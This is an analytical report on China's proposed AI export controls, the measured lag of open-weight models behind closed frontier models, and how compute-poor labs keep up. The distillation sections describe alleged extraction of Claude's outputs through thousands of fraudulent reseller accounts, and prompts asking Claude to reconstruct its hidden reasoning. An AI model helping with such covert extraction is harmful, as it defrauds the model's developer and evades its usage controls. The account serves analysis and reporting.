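Possible government limits on foreign access are a bigger threat to open release than any licence. In June and early July 2026, officials from China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force. The officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and about losing Chinese technology. Seven months earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues had seen no sign of an imminent change in policy, but they warned that a national security scare could bring one quickly.

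The rules that followed were milder. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public had until 15 November to comment. From the day of the notice until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the 23 technologies abroad or license them for foreign use.

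A ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they filed (CCTV News [央视新闻], 2026). Technology that is already public would fall outside the rules. Outright bans would cover technology such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and using AI to find software vulnerabilities would become a restricted technology. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster added that China would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

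According to the same account, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover the transfer of a Chinese model itself but not its use by foreigners through an API, a website or an app. Under these rules a Chinese lab can sell AI to foreigners as a service without asking anyone, but has to register before giving it to them as software. The argument about open weights assumes the reverse, that the downloadable model is the form no government can easily interfere with, which is true only of versions people have already downloaded.

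So far the labs have kept publishing. Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 22 October, and that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange its registration covered both recent and forthcoming models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The registration form asks for the recipient and destination country, which nobody can give for a file that anyone can download. That may be one reason the ministry proposes to let open releases through with little or no scrutiny.

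If Beijing does become stricter, it will probably start with the largest models, because they have serious hacking ability. The House committee cites a US developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. Under such a system, the small Qwen models would stay free to download, but foreign companies would lose access to the successors of K3.

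## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Chinese labs publish even their largest models, so anyone with enough hardware can run the same tests on Kimi or DeepSeek as on Claude or GPT. The best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models released roughly two to five months earlier on broad public tests, but the gap has more often been six months or longer on tests whose questions the developers have not seen.

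### Lags in months and gaps in points

A capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, or with an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first model to pass certain scores. DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to pass some of the same scores. The lag in this case was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

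The 4.3-month gap can be measured backward from January 2025, as the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model had just matched, or forward from September 2024, as the time o1-preview kept its lead. Both methods give the same number once an open-weight model has caught up. The current gap can only be measured backward, because nobody knows yet when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

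Sorting lags by the closed model's date would also make recent lags look too short. For scores that closed models first reached in September 2026, lags longer than about three months could not yet be measured in early December. Researchers therefore usually date a lag by the open-weight model's release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted 64 days from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had reached the same level. This backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

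The measured lag also depends on which release date is used, because customers can use a model as a service before they can download a copy. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. In August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

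The gap in points is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. It can be wide even when the lag in time is short. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Claude Fable 5, which came out the same month as GLM-5.2's score, scored 60.

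Dividing a gap in points by the rate of progress gives an estimate of the lag in months, but the estimate can be well off. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months, but for the same period Epoch measured that gap and a lag of only four months. This is probably partly because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open-weight model's score usually overshoots it, which widens the gap in points without lengthening the lag.

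### Three to four months on broad indexes

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by three months on average, with a gap of around 7 ECI points, about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

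The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and o3's score rose from about 144 in the October data to about 147 in the May data. Individual models' scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored exactly 150. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 and the lag would have been three months longer. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's.

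The Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags. From the index's 324 open-weight models up to June 2026, yaroslavvb picked the 23 that had beaten every earlier one. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. The index uses today's hard tests, and models from 2023 fail nearly all of them, so their scores are mostly noise.

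One way around that problem is to change the tests as the models change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, divides language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves. In each era a closed lab jumped ahead, and other labs then worked out how, partly by distillation. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first leading reasoning model. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

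Three eras are very few data points for a trend. By the time an open-weight model had matched the model that began an era, the closed labs had released better ones.

The 8.5-month lag is measured from o1-preview, the first leading reasoning model and the same closed model used in the worked case above. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025. The worked case's result therefore depends on the choice of test, since two reasonable choices give lags of 4.3 and 8.5 months behind the same model.

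The lag can also be measured by the length of task a model can handle. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest task a model can finish with a 50% success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trend lines to METR's data and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, which meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could manage tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla concluded that either kind of model would do for tasks under eight hours and neither would for tasks over twelve, so the difference mattered only in between. That range has surely moved up since, but the reasoning still explains how a lag of several months can make no difference to most of a company's work and a large difference to a small part of it.

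### Six to ten months on private tests

Because a public benchmark's questions are published, a lab can train on them or on very similar exercises. A study published in May 2026 therefore compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are kept wholly or mostly secret. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one, which gave about 110 lags.

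Open-weight models were four to six months behind the closed frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, which gives the trend some weight. Restricting the study to Chinese models barely changed the results after July 2024.

The widening gap conflicts with the halving that Cloutier and colleagues found, partly because the studies compared open-weight models with different closed models. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open-weight models took to catch the first leader of each era, while the May study counted every score that an open-weight model passed, including scores that older closed models had reached long before. The May study had few recent data points and predates K3.

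In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI chose the tests before it saw any results, and combined them with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

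CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it uses to report ability, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

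CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. DeepSeek's own report had V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months old. The test scores make it fairly clear where the other six months came from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
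| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Visual puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the maths and science tests, but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out from developers. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so the puzzles counted as much as three maths tests on which nearly every model scored over 90%. A buyer who needs help with maths but not puzzles would reasonably weight the fields differently and find a shorter lag.

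Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about equal to GPT-5.2, a lag of roughly six months, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6.

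Epoch found a similar lag for open-weight models, about seven months, on a test far from code and maths. In September 2026 it showed models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asked questions about the assembly.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the lag in hacking with particular care, because a US lab can apply safety filters on its own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model with the same abilities and run it without those filters. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

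The lag was longer on a simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

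Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its cybersecurity index, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had announced in August that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Both results can be correct, because a model can lead on one benchmark and trail far behind on an index that combines several.

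### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 changed the public argument more than any of these models. Until its launch, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the next day. Its evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. K3 ranked first there in front-end coding, which means building websites and user interfaces, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's general text ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

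K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Taboga reports. It beat Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work in many occupations. Only Fable 5 did better than K3 on AA-Briefcase, where models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for realistic business projects.

Mozilla compared K3 with its two main rivals, Sol and Fable 5, mostly using figures the developers had published. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures work through a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and Sol 88.8. K3 won tests of web research and spreadsheet work. It scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a test of real software engineering tasks, against Fable 5's 86.6. The widest gap was on GDPval-AA v2, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

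Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noticed some brittleness in the model and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is judging a competitor. But staff at SemiAnalysis, which has no model to sell, preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 beat it on the combined score of Cloutier and colleagues. They preferred it partly because of the software that Anthropic has built around it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He noted that its published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 used many tokens, about 130 million over the whole test suite, twice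 the median of other models. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison.

Hacking was K3's weakest area. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI had measured 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in its report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so in about half of them. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

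By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 27 July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 95 days earlier, on 23 April. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind the best closed one by 1 September, compared with Epoch's average of eight points for the first months of the year.

### The position in December 2026

On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337 points and a lag of 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and a lag of 177 days. By this measure, Chinese open-weight labs are about three months ahead of American ones.

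K3.1 Pro therefore trails by about as much as K3 did, although the closed labs released several new models in between. But the closed leaders are much further ahead on harder work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's new benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 19.3% of them and Fable 5.2 solved 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 10.9%, so every Chinese model on the list scored lower.

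For GDPx, SemiAnalysis deliberately chose fields where the most capable models are worth the most money, and left out fields such as government and real estate. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to work where customers will pay extra for frontier models, but a poor guide to ordinary office work. Its scores also can't be converted into a lag in months, because it is only a month old and has no history of closed-model scores to compare against.

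Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. For tasks that no model can yet do properly, it makes no difference to the customer that open-weight models trail the frontier.

### Why the estimates disagree

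The disagreements are easiest to see in the two models that most evaluators have tested. Each figure below is the age in months of the closed model that the open-weight model matched.

| Who measured, and on what | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on tests it chose | About 2 | About 2 or less (coding only) |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
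| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | – | 6 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, all fields | About 8 | About 6 |

Training towards public tests is probably the largest source of error that makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Cloutier and colleagues say a developer can easily raise a public score by building many practice exercises that closely resemble the test. Closed labs can do this too, but if every lab did it equally, private tests would show the same lag as public ones. The May study found a lag nearly twice as long on private tests. It suggests that the lag on real work may be longer still, since the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from, but it has no data to test this.

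Easy tests also hide differences between models. When every model scores above 90%, as on CAISI's maths tests, a better model has almost no room to score higher. Safety filters have a similar effect. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes refuse biology and cybersecurity tasks, which Kan and colleagues say lowered their GDPx scores. CAISI avoided this by testing US models with the filters off. Customers can't switch them off, though, so the filtered score may be more realistic for someone who does security research.

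Other errors make open-weight models look worse. Testers with private questions don't want to send them to a developer in China, so they often use a third-party host, which can run a model slightly wrong without anyone noticing. Such faults would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests. CAISI avoided third-party hosts for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the weights on servers it rented, and it checked its set-up by reproducing scores the developers had published. It still found lags of eight and six months, so bad hosting can't explain most of the difference between public and private tests. But CAISI reproduced only question-and-answer scores, so it could have missed a fault that appears only in long tasks with many steps.

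Test settings also affect the comparison. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Closed labs have sometimes had better access to the tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, and testers have exposed some ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models by sending them through the developers' APIs. If this raised the closed models' scores, they appeared to reach each level too early, which made the measured lag too long.

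Gaps in testing can make the measured lag too short or too long. If nobody has run the first closed model to reach a score, the lag is counted from the next one to reach it and comes out too short. If nobody has run the best open-weight model, the lag comes out too long. Benchmarks also usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky high score and lengthens the measured lag. The May study dropped cases where an important model was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those decisions, and the researchers reversed some of them, always to put a case back in.

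All of these lags compare publicly available models, but closed labs have better ones that they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 114 days after it finished training Mythos, probably in mid-February 2026. If the closed model that K3 matched was also held for 114 days, K3's lag would grow from 95 days to about seven months, minus the time that Moonshot held K3 before release. This doesn't affect companies choosing a supplier today, since they can't buy unreleased models, but it matters to investors because a US lab under price pressure may have a stronger model nearly ready to sell.

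## How labs with less computing power stay close

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading US labs while using far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic. How long US labs can charge extra for better models depends partly on whether Chinese labs can stay this close with so much less computing power.

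A smaller budget mostly delays a lab. Suppose, for illustration, that ability depends only on computing power and that the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year. A lab with a tenth as much reaches the leader's present level after

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months. The lags that testers measured for 2026 models run from two months to ten, so the followers must be getting more out of each chip. If some trick made their chips five times as productive and did nothing for the leader's, the gap would shrink to twofold and the lag to six months. In this simple model the lag stays the same for as long as the ratio does, however large the difference in dollars becomes. Epoch suspects that something like this has happened: the ratio hasn't changed much, so neither has the lag.

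A technique helps a lab with less computing power catch up only if it benefits that lab more than its rivals. If a new method doubles what every lab's chips can do, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. Epoch applies this test to three ways of catching up: inventing more efficient methods, copying other labs' ideas and training on a stronger model's outputs.

### Inventing more efficient methods

A lab that is short of chips has good reason to try unproven methods that save computing. A rich lab loses far more when such a method fails, because its training runs are many times larger, so it tends to stay with methods it trusts. DeepSeek developed two well-known methods that save computing. Multi-head latent attention compresses the working memory that a model keeps of the text so far. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever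 earned a good score. It compares a group of answers to the same question with one another, so there is no need to train a second model to predict the scores.

The richer labs probably gain at least as much from inventing, though. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of computing power, and AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, also become more useful as training runs grow. Rich labs can outbid the others for researchers too. Epoch puts junior pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the reasoning model. Once DeepSeek publishes a method, its richer rivals can use it as well.

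### Copying ideas

Ideas spread through gossip, job changes and published papers, and knowing that something can be done also helps. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, working from only a rough description. Their version scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for the original, and may have used about half the computing. Reasoning models spread in the same way. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

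But copying takes time and chips. A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would have made further progress by then. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could learn everything they needed by copying. Ideas also flow both ways, most easily from labs that publish their weights and methods. Epoch therefore doubts that copying closes much of a tenfold gap.

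### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation favours the poorer lab more clearly, because the company with the best public model has no stronger one to buy examples from. The poorer lab writes a large set of prompts, sends them to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model further on them until it tends to give similar answers. In the original version of the technique, the student model learns from the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually get only the finished text, which carries much less information but still gives the lab examples of the behaviour it wants.

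Training examples generated by a larger model cost little compared with training a large model from scratch. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train its smaller R1 models. At $25 per million output tokens, the price Taboga lists for Claude Opus 4.8, that much text would cost about $100,000. Taboga also quotes estimates that the computing for training GPT-4 cost $79 million and for Meta's Llama 3.1 cost $170 million.

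It is harder to say how much computing distillation saves. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving was several-fold on a test of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a maths test. A gap that wide suggests that the larger figure applies to one narrow skill. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, provides broader evidence. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. Epoch also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

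Some of these comparisons measure data and others measure parameters. Epoch thinks distillation probably reduces the computing needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That would be enough to explain a lag of months when computing power alone would predict well over a year.

### The accusations and the replies

Everyone in the dispute accepts that distillation works and that labs routinely use it on their own models. They disagree about distilling a competitor's model without permission. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

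Anthropic published the first detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

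The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger. The company now accused seven Chinese labs, and attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A news story carried by the radio station WDEZ gives the figure for Alibaba as more than 151 million between May and July 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has suggested that one exchange might run to 10,000 tokens. On that assumption the volumes look like this:

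| Lab | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | September (may include some of the February total) | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

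If 4 billion tokens were enough to train the small R1 models, the totals for MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba are easily large enough to matter. DeepSeek's total is small, and would have cost under $40,000 at the Opus price. The evidence in Anthropic's figures is weakest against DeepSeek, the lab that did most to start the alarm about Chinese AI, though DeepSeek may have collected more from other US companies.

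Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It said that over ten days Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), describes one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company whose requests contained internal code and working passwords. If the charge is true, some people who judged Kimi through Moonshot's own service were partly judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's, avoid this problem, as do companies that run the model themselves.

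On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of the data. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's figure had always excluded earlier research and experiments.

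Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out, and GPT-5, which is on the list, appeared in August 2025, after the stated period ended. Later updates to V3 and R1 might account for part of the list. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly copied, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. The advisory also isn't wholly independent of Anthropic, since SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as including the story of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. The claim that distillation is the core rests on the scale and sophistication of the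 campaigns, which can't show how much worse the models would have been without it.

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the forwarded requests, and DeepSeek did not reply to a query sent outside office hours. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted.

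*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot's fullest reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's dates are a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable. Fable 5 had also been online for three days in June, and a lab can add distilled data in the last stage of training, which takes much less time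 than the rest. The agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable data.

Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations because it competes with the accused labs and has long supported chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But its details are specific, it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, and the accused labs have not offered a different account of the traffic. Several Chinese labs probably did use distillation on a large scale. How much it contributed to their progress is unknown, and Taboga treats the effectiveness of distillation as an open question.

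### Long tasks and hidden reasoning

A student model learns from the teacher's finished work. It sees what a good step looks like from positions that the teacher reached, and very little of the positions that a weaker model gets into after a mistake. Suppose the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step and can't recover. The chance that it fails somewhere in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

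If the student model makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers from one, it fails about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. On average, it spends 37 of the hundred steps off course, compared with one for a model that recovers immediately. To complete thousand-step tasks as reliably as hundred-step ones, its error rate must be about ten times lower. A student can therefore look nearly as good as its teacher on short questions but do much worse on tasks that take a day.

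The formula exaggerates, because real agents can recover from mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. But a teacher's transcripts convey recovery worse than any other skill, since the teacher seldom makes the student's mistakes. Models usually learn to recover through large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts. That requires practice environments and many chips, and Epoch expects the poorer labs to have to pay for both.

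A rival's model can still help with part of this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against marking schemes for reinforcement learning, and distillers also use such models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. But the student model has to make the attempts itself, on its own lab's hardware. UK AISI's hacking results are consistent with this, since open-weight models had a longer lag on the simulated network attack than on short tasks.

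Closed labs can also withhold a model's reasoning, the most useful part of its answer. This reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the developer can show customers only a summary, or nothing. A model trained only on the final answers has to learn how to reach them on its own. The alleged distillers tried to get around this. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such a reconstruction may be useful for training, but it may not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

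Copying also tends to make a model look better on public tests than it is. Epoch warns that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks but be weaker in general. In an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. This may partly explain why open-weight models trail by longer on private tests than on public ones.

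### The economics of following

A lab that relies on a leader's outputs can stay close, but it can't use them to overtake the leader overall, because it can learn from a model only after the leader has built it. It can still beat the leader at a narrow skill by combining distilled data with its own reinforcement learning, as K3 did in the rankings for front-end coding.

This makes the leader's technical advantage temporary. It can charge extra for what the followers' models can't yet do, but it must have a better model ready by the time they catch up. The followers avoid some research costs, including those of many failed experiments, so they can charge less and still cover their costs sooner. Epoch names research costs as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. But if cheap open-weight models took so much revenue that the US labs cut back their research, the followers would have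 fewer new abilities to copy and would have to develop them on their own smaller budgets. This counts against the strong form of the argument, in which the US labs fail and open-weight models keep improving as before.

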